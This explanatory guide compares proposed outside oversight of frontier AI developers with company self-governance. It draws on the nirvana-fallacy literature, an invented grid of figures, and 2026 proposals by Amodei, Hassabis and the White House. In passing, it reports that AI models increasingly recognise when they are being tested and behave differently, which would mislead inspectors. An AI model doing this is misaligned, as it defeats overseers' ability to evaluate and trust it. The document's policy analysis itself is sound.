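# How to Compare Proposed AI Oversight with the Self-Governance of AI Companies

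## What is being compared

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. Frontier developers, also called labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies mostly decide for themselves how to test a new model for dangers and whether to release it. Many people, including some of the companies' chief executives, now want an outside overseer to share in those decisions or take over some of them. Anyone who proposes such an overseer is claiming that things would go better with one than without one.

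### What the companies do by themselves

Self-governance is the set of rules, tests, committees and pauses that a frontier developer imposes on itself, alone or with others. Its central document is usually a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it applies if it finds them. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

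Most of these frameworks rely on thresholds. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, or if the tests cannot rule out that it has, the company has promised to add safeguards. These might include tighter limits on who may use the model or stronger protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, where they set the thresholds and what a company must do after a model reaches one.

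Internal review comes between the tests and the release. Staff attack the model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), and the company's leadership decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies often set their risk tolerance only implicitly, through ordinary policies and habits. Some judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. That standard loosens as rivals release riskier models. As of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk.

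Developers also publish reports on their models, usually called system cards or model cards, which describe test results and safeguards. They invite outside testers too, including private ones such as METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models. Another tester is a US federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, said in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that the companies were promising to write their own auditing parameters and to choose who would grade them.

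Finally, a developer can postpone a model's release, limit it to a few customers, or delay training, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it put off work on its next model by at least six weeks. No rule required that delay or sets when it must end.

Self-governance in this sense now operates alongside some state law. California enacted a law on frontier models, S.B. 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm. A comparison made today therefore sets a new proposal against self-governance plus limited state law, and the proposal can be credited only with what it adds to both.

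### The forms of outside oversight

An oversight regime is an arrangement in which someone outside the company has the power to inspect, set rules, publish findings or impose consequences. A tester whom the company invites, and may stop inviting, belongs to self-governance even if the tester works for the government. A pact among companies that no outsider enforces is also self-governance. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something close to such a pact, with shared standards and limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) pointed out that they left open what role governments would play and what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

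The table lists the main forms of oversight, roughly from lightest to strictest, with self-governance in the first row for contrast. Each entry describes the usual arrangement, and a particular proposal may differ.

| Form | Who sets the rules | Who can inspect | Who can punish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance | The company | Its own staff and whomever it invites | The company itself; customers and courts after the fact | The company |
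| Disclosure duties | A legislature decides what companies must publish; each company writes its own safety framework | Usually nobody by right; officials and the public read what the company publishes | A public prosecutor or regulator, chiefly for missing or false statements | The company for compliance, taxpayers for enforcement |
| Accredited auditors | A government or standards body, which also licenses the auditors | The auditor | A regulator; the auditor can only refuse its approval | Usually the company under audit |
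| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | The organisation, with its government supervisor's consent | The organisation's examiners | The organisation, by fine, suspension or expulsion; the supervisor can step in | Member companies, through fees |
| Agency that can block releases | The agency, within limits that a legislature sets | Agency staff or testers whom the agency licenses | The agency, by refusing permission or seeking fines | Taxpayers, or companies through fees |
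| International body | Member governments, by treaty | The body's inspectors, where the treaty admits them | Mostly the member governments, after the body reports a breach | Member governments |

American states have found disclosure duties the easiest form of oversight to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, European and industry schemes and finds four duties in all of them: to write a safety framework, to publish it (redacted if necessary), to assess a model's risks and to reduce them. The leading companies were already doing roughly this, so the law's main addition is that a company can no longer quietly stop.

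Requiring outside auditors is more contentious. Legislators in California and New York included mandatory outside evaluation in their bills but removed it before the governor signed. Illinois kept the requirement in S.B. 315. Accreditation matters because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. But an accrediting body needs a standard to judge auditors by, and Andrew Strait, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that no universal standards exist for testing the safety and security of AI systems.

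A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government supervisor. The usual American model is FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The label can mislead, because a body that can refuse a release belongs with the blocking agencies, whatever it is called and whoever funds it. In August 2026 David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, attacked a proposed "FINRA for AI", saying it would test and approve models before release and report to the government. He called the "self" in its name "a total fig leaf", in remarks that appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). The outlet is partisan, and the description of the plan comes from an opponent.

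The US government came close to adopting the blocking agency in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered requiring a government review before such models were released. The order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme, as CSIS recounts.

One argument for an international body is that models cross borders easily. A model from one country can do harm in another, and a company may relocate to escape strict rules. Bengio and colleagues weigh this argument against the drawbacks of coordination, including lost sovereignty, long negotiations and less room for countries to experiment.

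The ranking by strictness is only rough, because overseers with more access do not always have more power to punish. An evaluator working inside the company with an employee's access may learn more than an agency that tests only the finished model, but have no power to stop anything. An international body comes last because it binds governments as well as companies, but it may well punish less effectively than a national agency. Many proposals combine several rows, so the table is better for identifying a proposal's parts than for classifying it as a whole.

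### Three problems that every form shares

The company knows more than the overseer because it has the model, the training records and the people who built it, while outsiders see only what it shows them. Anthropic's training delay is a small example. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, noted that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for training and nobody outside will see the new one, so Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the postponement. A legal duty to tell the truth can narrow this gap without an inspection. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, and for that reason even this critic believed that something had moved. Such a duty does not reveal what the company itself has failed to find out, which is a growing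 problem because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

A developer that slows down for safety can lose ground to its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that recruits and customers reward responsible practices and that rivals then copy them, though he grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. An overseer can hold every company in its territory to the same pace, which no single company can do. However, governments also compete with one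 another, and a regulator that believes its country is falling behind will be tempted to approve a model without enough scrutiny.

Overseers are also open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions bend towards the interests of the firms it regulates. Capture can make rules too soft, as when an auditor depends on the company's fees, or too strict in the wrong places, as when large firms welcome costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. Sacks has made the second charge against Anthropic. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he said that its lobbyists wanted the law to cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use, and that this threshold would include many smaller companies. Sacks is an opponent, and his accusation would need checking against the draft bill. The definitions in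 a proposed law do deserve attention, because a single number can determine which companies the law burdens. OpenAI has said that federal rules should apply only to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Self-governance has no regulator to capture, but its internal reviewers are paid by the company whose models they review.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

This became a political question within a few months. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI, which had resisted regulation before, declared voluntary commitments inadequate and asked Congress for binding rules, as The Standard reported. Three days later Amodei called for a slower pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman agreed with him. Sacks immediately told them to "go ahead". In a post that appears in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*,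 he wrote that the two companies were themselves the frontier, so they could slow down without new regulation, and that if they refused, the public would know they were after regulatory capture. In an essay on 30 November Amodei went further and outlined a federal law that, according to UA.News, would let a regulator ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. He also announced Anthropic's own delay in the essay. Within two days Sacks had renewed the charge of capture. Amodei was concerned with what all the companies would do, including those that would rather not slow down, while Sacks was discussing what two of them could do. Neither argument settles whether a regulator would do better, which depends on how both arrangements perform in practice.

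### The steps of the comparison

The work goes in this order, since each step needs the results of the ones before it.

1. Choose the footing and keep to it for both sides. Judge both by how they would perform if everyone followed the written rules competently, or judge both by how they perform with real staff, budgets and politics.
2. State the proposal precisely enough to compare: which companies it covers, what the overseer may see and do, and who pays for it.
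3. Establish what self-governance does in practice, from the companies' conduct as well as their published policies.
4. Project that conduct forward to get the baseline, the best estimate of what would happen over time if nobody adopted the proposal. Companies, laws and models will all change while a new overseer is still hiring.
5. Estimate how the proposal would operate once adopted, allowing for the three problems above.
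6. Test both estimates against the record of other industries that have tried something similar.
7. Weigh the options, and find out which of the uncertain estimates would reverse the result if they turned out wrong.

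## Judge both sides on the same footing

The first step is to choose whether to judge institutions as designed, assuming people competently follow the written rules, or as operated, by what happens in practice. The gap between how an institution would perform as designed and how it actually performs is its implementation shortfall. A company may promise in its safety framework to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready, but managers may still rush the release because a rival is about to launch. A legislature may give an agency the power to inspect every frontier developer but fund only six inspectors.

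In a matched comparison, both sides are judged by their design or both by how they work in practice. Mismatched comparisons are easy to make because a proposal exists only on paper, while the present arrangement has a record of mistakes. Economists argued over this error in the 1960s, in a dispute about who should pay for research, and most of what they worked out also applies to AI oversight.

### Demsetz's reply to Arrow

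In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that private companies would spend too little on research. Research often fails, and no insurer will cover the loss. Inventors capture only part of the value of what they discover, since competitors study the product and employees change jobs. And because knowledge costs almost nothing to share once someone has it, any price for it excludes people who could have used it.

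Arrow described an imaginary economy with a market in "commodity-options" to show what real economies lack. These are contracts to deliver a good only if a stated condition comes true, such as wheat if the rains are good. With enough of them, a company could pass on any risk it did not want, and nobody would turn down a promising project merely because it was risky. Real economies have only rough substitutes, such as insurance and company shares. Insurers also limit their cover because fully insured people take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Arrow concluded that the best allocation of resources would require the government, or some other body that does not work for profit, to finance research.

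Harold Demsetz, in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), objected to Arrow's inference that the government should remedy the market's faults. Arrow had compared the market with a model in which every risk can be sold, but he had not compared the government with anything before recommending it. Demsetz called this the nirvana approach, and many economists now call it the nirvana fallacy. This approach judges an existing institution against an ideal instead of a real alternative. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other, and he thought those who did not were prone to three fallacies.

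He called one "the grass is always greener". It means finding a fault in one institution and concluding that another would do better, without examining it. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, compares this to a judge who watches only one of two skaters and then gives the prize to the other.

The fallacy of the free lunch is to treat a cost as a defect. Arrow counted the missing commodity-options against the market, but setting up and running a market in them costs money, and some may cost more than they are worth. Demsetz compared this with iron ore. Miners leave some ore in the ground because digging it out would cost too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. Similarly, a frontier developer that has not tested a model for every conceivable misuse has not necessarily tested too little, and an outside overseer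 would also have to stop somewhere. The analogy is limited because a company stops testing when another test is no longer worth the money to it, while much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. The company may therefore stop too early, and Demsetz would ask whether an overseer would choose a better stopping point.

A critic commits the "people could be different" fallacy by blaming an institution for an ordinary human trait and then assuming that the people in its replacement won't share it. Investors dislike risk because they could lose money, but officials also dislike it because they could lose votes. Demsetz thought that a better postal service was technically possible but that politicians held back because postal workers might lose their jobs. A proposal for AI oversight relies on this fallacy if it works only when inspectors ignore their own job prospects.

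Arrow was less naive than this makes him sound. At the end of his paper, he asked how a government would decide what to spend on research and how it would keep the spending efficient. He wrote that one would need to examine the motives behind government decisions, and he cited Charles Hitch, a colleague at the RAND Corporation, who believed that officials avoided risky research and centralised too much. Hitch's own comment, in the same volume, provides the kind of evidence Demsetz was asking for about how government operates in practice. Hitch recalled that before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money and the Army Air Corps flew them against one another. By the time he was writing, prototypes had become so expensive that the Air Force chose among drawings instead. Companies exaggerated what their designs could do, and the Air Force tended to favour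 the most optimistic bid.

According to the Fraser Institute, Demsetz acknowledged those last paragraphs but complained that they never led Arrow to reconsider his verdict on the market. The complaint is partly fair, but Arrow was describing what the best possible allocation would require, which is a weaker claim than saying a real government would improve on the market. Readers who wanted a government programme could easily miss the difference.

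People on Demsetz's side can make the opposite mistake. The Fraser Institute chapter describes the absence of many commodity-options as "a market success", on the ground that markets weed out goods whose costs exceed their value. Demsetz's reasoning supports only the weaker conclusion that their absence does not prove a failure. Calling it a success requires assuming that the market weeds out the right goods, which is an assumption about the market as designed.

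### What a critic has to show

Ronald Coase, another economist, had made a similar complaint in 1964, which Daniel Cole quotes in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*. Coase granted that thinking about a perfect system may suggest improvements to a real one. But he thought the habit had done more harm than good, because it distracted economists from asking how the alternatives would work in practice. He wrote that we choose between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures", and that the choice is usually a small one, such as whether to reorganise an agency or amend one provision of a statute. Much of the argument over AI oversight is about choices of this kind. For example, it is easier to decide whether the federal testers at CAISI should have a right to examine new models, which they now do by agreement, than whether government or industry should control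 AI.

Oliver Williamson turned the complaint into a test, the remediableness criterion. Williamson (2000), in *The New Institutional Economics*, argues that we should presume an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a better feasible alternative and put it in place with an expected net gain. He gives his reason in the published text of his Nobel lecture, Williamson (2018). Policy analysts had long recognised that private bargaining is imperfect and has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding information, negotiating and enforcing agreements, but they had no matching idea of failure in the public sector and in effect treated its transaction costs as zero.

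The criterion has three working parts:

- The alternative must be feasible, which rules out any institution that works only if its staff know everything or want nothing for themselves.
- The cost of getting there counts. An overseer that would be the better choice if everyone were starting from nothing may still not be worth the price of the change.
- A critic can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacle to a better arrangement is unfair.

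Williamson gives predatory behaviour by an established business as an example of an unfair obstacle, and money already invested in the old arrangement as an obstacle that may justify waiting. If an AI overseer is politically impossible only because the companies it would regulate have paid to keep it that way, its impossibility is not evidence that self-governance works well. People who accept this criterion can still disagree about which obstacles are unfair, because that is a political judgement.

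Fabella (2016), writing in the *Philippine Review of Economics*, calls a fault in the market a "proto-failure". He argues that when the state is also imperfect, such a fault is necessary but not sufficient for government intervention to be useful. By this reasoning, a company's release of an unsafe model shows that there is something for an overseer to improve, but we need separate evidence that the proposed overseer would improve it.

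The alternatives also tend to fail together, a point central to the work of the legal scholar Neil Komesar. Cole describes his dispute with Richard Epstein, a law professor who favours strong property rights and wanted courts to award compensation for far more of the regulations that lower the value of people's land. Komesar answered that courts can hear only a small fraction of the resulting claims. A judiciary large enough to hear them all would be a different institution from the one Epstein admired, and might provoke a political backlash. Komesar concluded that most property owners might be better off with the faulty legislatures they already had.

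Cole notes that a remedy can fail for the same reasons as the thing it replaces, so people alternate between calling for government when markets fail and for markets when government fails. In *A Comparative Institutional Approach to Law and Legal Institutions*, George Barker (1996) lists the usual causes of failure as scarce resources, costly information, people's limited understanding of complicated situations, and self-interest. Barker, who was chief analyst at the New Zealand Treasury, warned that the state faces largely the same pitfalls as private arrangements and some of its own.

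Several of these causes would hamper an AI overseer as much as they hamper the companies. A model that behaves better when tested will mislead a government inspector as easily as the company's own staff, and both the overseer and the companies need experts, who are scarce. Commercial competition, however, mainly affects the companies. An overseer has no product to launch, though its government may worry about falling behind another country. Because a difficulty that affects both sides equally gives no reason to switch, the case for an overseer should rest on causes like competition, which weaken the companies more.

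Cole also argues that Demsetz broke his own rule. In a 1967 paper on property rights, two years before he named the nirvana approach, Demsetz tried to explain why private ownership seems to arise in almost every society. Starting from the history of an indigenous people in Canada, he imagined a community that hunted on shared land and could change its hunting rules only if every member agreed. Any member could hold out for a better deal, so regulating the land would be slow and costly. Demsetz concluded that private ownership was preferable. Cole points out that he did not estimate the cost of converting the shared land into private property. Under the same unanimity rule, every member would presumably have to agree on who got which piece.

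Cole argues that Demsetz's analysis was too thin to support his conclusion about private property, not that the conclusion was wrong. Demsetz's comparison was biased against collective rules, whereas Arrow's was biased against the market. More recently, McGinnis and Stippich (2024) apply the idea of the nirvana fallacy to court-imposed antitrust remedies and suggest, like Demsetz, that the market may be the better institution, though far from perfect. They may be right, but that conclusion needs its own evidence on how badly concentrated markets perform, just as a case for intervention needs evidence on how well the remedies perform.

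### The grid

The problem fits in a table with four cells. P is the performance of the proposal, S is the performance of self-governance, and an asterisk marks performance as designed. The figures are invented and give the number of unsafe releases each arrangement would stop out of every 100 that companies would otherwise make.

| | As designed | As operated | Implementation shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
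| Proposal | P* = 90 | P = 50 | 40 |
| Self-governance | S* = 80 | S = 40 | 40 |

Even if both sides worked as designed, neither would catch all 100 unsafe releases, because people who follow good rules competently still miss things. Catching all 100 is the ideal that Demsetz called nirvana. A critic who counts the 60 that self-governance lets through has so far compared it only with that ideal.

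The proposal leads self-governance by 90 − 80 = 10 when both are judged as designed, and by 50 − 40 = 10 when both are judged as operated. The leads are equal only because we invented the same shortfall, 40, for each side.

Now suppose that an advocate of the proposal compares it as designed with self-governance as operated. The result is P* − S = 90 − 40 = 50. To see where the extra 40 comes from, add and subtract P:

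P* − S = (P − S) + (P* − P)

The first bracket is the proposal's real advantage of 10, and the second is its shortfall of 40, which the comparison counts as a benefit.

An opponent who compares the proposal as operated with self-governance as designed gets P − S* = 50 − 80 = −30. Adding and subtracting S gives:

P − S* = (P − S) − (S* − S)

Here the real advantage is again 10, but the comparison subtracts the companies' shortfall of 40 from it. So comparing the same two institutions can show a large win for regulation or a clear win for self-governance, depending on which side gets the benefit of the doubt, even if neither side falsifies a number.

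The mismatch also hides declines in the performance of the institution each side favours. If the legislature cuts the agency's budget and P falls from 50 to 30, the proposal becomes worse than self-governance by 10, but the advocate's figure stays at +50 because it does not include P. If companies begin to ignore their own safety frameworks and S falls from 40 to 20, the proposal's real lead grows to 30, but the opponent's figure stays at −30.

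The dispute of autumn 2026 partly fits this pattern. Sacks compared a slowdown that OpenAI and Anthropic could undertake voluntarily with a captured regulator, which is close to comparing S* with P. A case for Amodei's regulator would make the opposite mistake if it assumed that the regulator could recognise a dangerous model and would dare to ban it.

One more rearrangement shows how the two matched comparisons relate:

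P − S = (P* − S*) − [(P* − P) − (S* − S)]

The proposal's lead in practice equals its lead on paper minus the amount by which its shortfall exceeds that of self-governance. Komesar's point is useful here because if the same causes weaken both institutions about equally, the shortfalls nearly cancel, and a comparison on paper is a fair guide to practice. But if the proposal is for a new agency with no experienced staff, its shortfall may well be larger, at least for the first few years.

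The grid measures only one thing and leaves out safe releases that an overseer would wrongly block, the money spent, and the time needed to set anything up. A full comparison would repeat the grid for each of these, judging both sides by the same standard.

### What ideals are for

Philosophers have objected that comparing only real arrangements leaves us without an ideal to aim for. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described what a just society would look like if everyone complied with its principles, and held that only such an account lets us understand the injustices of actual societies systematically. David Estlund, in *Utopophobia* (2020), argues that a high standard can be correct even if nobody will live up to it. For example, companies ought not to understate the risks of their models, even if every one of them can be relied on to do so.

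Amartya Sen replied to Rawls in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that ranking two options does not require knowing the best one. We can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and another peak without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. A description of the perfect society also would not tell us which of two imperfect ones to prefer. Sen gives the example of a person who likes red wine best but prefers white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red.

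Demsetz was closer to a compromise than his reputation suggests. In a passage reproduced on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he allows the use of an ideal as a standard, provided that every practical alternative is measured against it. The grid shows why this is harmless. Against an ideal of 100, self-governance falls short by 60 and the proposal by 50, so the difference between them is still 10. The ideal cancels out because it applies to both sides. It matters in another way, because choosing it meant deciding to count unsafe releases. Estlund can keep his high standard too, since he does not deny that practical plans must allow for how people will behave.

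Using an ideal as a destination is riskier, because half of a good reform isn't necessarily good. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved this in 1956 with their theory of the second best. Under this theory, if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting the rest is generally no longer the best policy. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* states that, as a result, when an economy violates two or more of the conditions, meeting one more of them may not be an improvement, and violating another may even help.

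The usual illustration is a factory that is both a monopoly and a polluter. It has a reason to produce too little, because that keeps its price up, and a reason to produce too much, because it does not pay for the damage from its smoke. The two effects partly offset each other. If a court breaks up the monopoly but does nothing about the smoke, output and pollution both rise, and the town may end up worse off.

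Oversight proposals have parts that depend on each other in this way. Suppose a bill requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and to publish whatever they find. Together, the two duties would stop 90 unsafe releases in 100, but the legislature keeps only the duty to publish. A company that must publish what it finds, but doesn't have to test, has a new reason to test less. The number of unsafe releases stopped might then fall from 40 to 30, even though the law has moved closer to the ideal. The theorem means that nobody can infer the value of the California and New York laws, which kept disclosure without outside evaluation, from the value of the complete package. It does not imply that these laws do harm, and both require companies to assess risks, which reduces the particular danger in this example.

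*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* objects that the theorem is too general to use and amounts to filling "imaginary economic boxes", an allusion to an old quarrel about categories into which economists could not sort any actual industry. The objection has some force, because almost any reform might interact badly with some fault elsewhere, and an opponent who says only that it might has not shown anything. The theorem has a narrower practical use, which is to direct attention to the version of a proposal that is likely to pass, and to the parts of it that would stop working, or have the opposite effect, if the legislature removed another part.

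### When realism becomes an excuse

Judging institutions as they operate in practice means predicting that people will fail to do what they should. Some critics see this as excusing them. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a case involving such a prediction in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. He is able to do so, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. If he declines, the editor will find someone less qualified who will write it.

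Possibilists believe that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, believe that he ought to decline, given what he would actually do. The objection to actualism is that it excuses the professor from a duty because he is lazy. Jackson and Pargetter answer that he is still open to criticism, because he ought to accept and write the review, taken together, and does wrong by not doing so. He ought to avoid only the act of accepting without writing the review.

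The disagreement is sharpest when a person makes predictions about his own behavior. The editor's position is easier because she is predicting what another person will do. If she knows the professor's habits, she should ask someone else, and doing so doesn't excuse him. Most people who compare oversight regimes are in the editor's position. A legislator who predicts that companies will miss dangers under commercial pressure is deciding how to respond, and can still blame the companies for missing them. The same legislator may also have to predict that future legislatures will underfund the agency.

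A prediction of failure is a much weaker argument when it comes from someone who controls the outcome. A chief executive may argue for a regulator because her own company cannot be trusted to follow its safety framework, but she could start by making the company follow it. A legislator who votes against an agency because it will lack money, and then votes against its budget, helps cause the shortage he predicted. Both predictions may be accurate, and an outsider should use them. They are also stronger arguments from the speakers themselves when the speakers really cannot act alone. A company that would lose its customers to a less careful rival has some claim to that exception.

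Realism can also bias the comparison towards the status quo. Williamson's criterion includes a presumption in favour of the present arrangement, and a new institution will always have less of a track record, so a sceptic can keep asking for evidence that only adoption could supply. *The Reversal Test* (2006), by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a check on this bias. Someone who believes that a change in one direction would be bad, and that a change in the opposite direction would be bad too, should explain why the present level is about the best one. If they don't, we should suspect an attachment to the status quo.

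Suppose someone opposes giving federal testers a right to examine unreleased AI models. If they would also like to end the voluntary agreements that give testers access now, their view is at least consistent. If not, they need a reason to think the present amount of access is right, since it emerged from a series of political compromises. There are good reasons, such as that change is disruptive and that companies may share more with testers they invite than with testers they must admit. Once someone states such a reason, other people can check it. The same test applies to someone who defends an existing agency against every cut and every expansion.

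Bostrom and Ord also devised a stronger version, the double reversal test. Suppose a sudden shortage of qualified staff weakened the companies' own testing, and the government appointed an inspector to make up for it. A few years later, the shortage ends and the companies' testing recovers. Anyone who would still keep the inspector has some reason to want one today, even without a shortage. By then, though, the government would already have paid to recruit and train her. The comparison should include an estimate of that cost, which may be small.

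### When a best-case comparison is legitimate

It is still fair to discuss institutions as designed, so long as both sides get the same treatment. G. A. Cohen's well-known defence of socialism, *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), begins with a camping trip on which friends share their equipment and work without charging one another. Cohen found this attractive and asked whether a society could run on similar principles. In his reply, *Why Not Capitalism?* (2014), the philosopher Jason Brennan objected that Cohen had compared ideal socialists with the selfish capitalists of real life. Brennan imagined a village of equally kind and generous people who own private property and trade with one another, and he argued that it would be the better place to live.

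A defender of Cohen could answer that the matching is not so simple, because Cohen believed that markets run on greed and fear by their nature, so a market full of saints would no longer be a proper example of one. The dispute is over which traits belong to an institution's design and which are failures to carry it out, and it arises for AI as well. Judging self-governance as designed means assuming that a company follows its safety framework competently. But the company also writes the framework, under commercial pressure, and can write a lenient one. The leniency is then part of the design, and S* should reflect it. Counting it as part of the shortfall makes the company's rules look better than they are. Similarly, if a statute gives an agency no right to see training records, P* must not include what the agency would have learned from them.

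Comparing the designs of proposed oversight and company self-governance helps identify faults that better staff and more money could not fix. It also suits someone who is still drafting a bill and can change its terms. A decision about whether to adopt the bill should rest on how each system would operate in practice, unless there is reason to think that both would fall short of their designs by about the same amount.

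A comparison that idealises only one side can still be conclusive if that side loses. Suppose a proposed agency with flawless staff would stop 35 of every 100 unsafe releases, and companies now stop 40. Real staff will presumably do no better than flawless ones, so the agency would do worse than the companies on this measure, and there is no need to estimate how far real staff would fall short. Or suppose an agency with its expected budget would stop 85, while companies would stop 80 if they kept every promise in their frameworks. The agency then does better on this measure however many of those promises the companies keep.

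This shortcut assumes that practice is never better than the rules. That is usually safe, but officials sometimes work around a bad rule, and companies sometimes do more than their policies require. Anthropic's training delay may be an example. Anyone who uses the shortcut in favour of a regulator should therefore check whether the companies have been doing better than their written commitments, because S is then higher than S*.

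## State the proposal precisely enough to compare

In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed regulating AI much as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA instead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called these an "FAA for AI" and a "FINRA for AI". It reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release, while Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body that would start with voluntary reviews.

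The slogans distinguish the two plans, but they are too vague to compare with anything else. "An FAA for AI" suggests that every new model would wait for official approval, because an airline can't fly passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified it. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". But the more detailed *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published with his essay, describes an agency that reads reports from the company and an outside evaluator, and may act if it finds one of four listed violations. Models would not have to wait for its approval. Anthropic offers this design as one option and adds that policymakers could begin with something lighter. An estimate of how many dangerous models "an FAA for AI" would stop depends on which of these institutions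 the estimator has in mind.

### The fields to fill in

A proposal is ready for comparison when a reader can answer these questions from its text, or can see which ones the text leaves open:

1. Coverage: which models and companies do the rules apply to?
2. Trigger: what starts a review (a release, a training run, a date, an accident)?
3. Access: what may the overseer see, and does it have a right to see it?
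4. Risks: which harms count?
5. Decision: who decides that a model is unsafe, and by what standard?
6. Sanctions: what can happen to a company that breaks the rules?
7. Appointment and money: who chooses the overseers, and who pays them?
8. Appeal: who can overturn a decision, and how quickly?
9. Duration: how long does a review take?
10. Lateness: what happens if the overseer misses its deadline?
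11. Displacement: which existing laws and powers would the proposal replace?

The list includes displacement because a federal bill may cancel state rules. If it does, the loss of whatever those rules were achieving counts against the bill.

It is easy to forget to specify what happens when a review is late, but that rule can reverse the effect of the rest of the proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory testing by CAISI that would let a company release its model if CAISI does not finish in time. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test their models. Suppose companies submit ten frontier models in a year and the overseer has the staff and budget to review six. If companies may release after the deadline, four models reach the public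 without a completed review, but if they must wait, those four are still in the queue at the end of the year, including any that are safe and useful.

### Three designs from 2026

Amodei set out his design in two instalments. The June framework covers companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Sacks objected to the computing threshold, but the financial condition would exempt a small company, at least in the June version. Covered companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of it.

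On 30 November Amodei added what he called an early outline of legislation, with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators would work inside a company with access like an employee's. The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. The waiting period restricts a company's internal use of the model and, as described, does not delay its sale, so it is not a pre-release review.

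In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes defining a frontier model by its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The standards body would choose the benchmarks and update them. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the testing method had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whichever country it came from. Hassabis does not specify who would make that judgment about the method.

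Three days after he published this, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-like plan of its own. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission would supervise the new body. Fortune (2026) points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. These reports don't give enough detail to fill most of the fields, so the table below has no column for the administration's plan.

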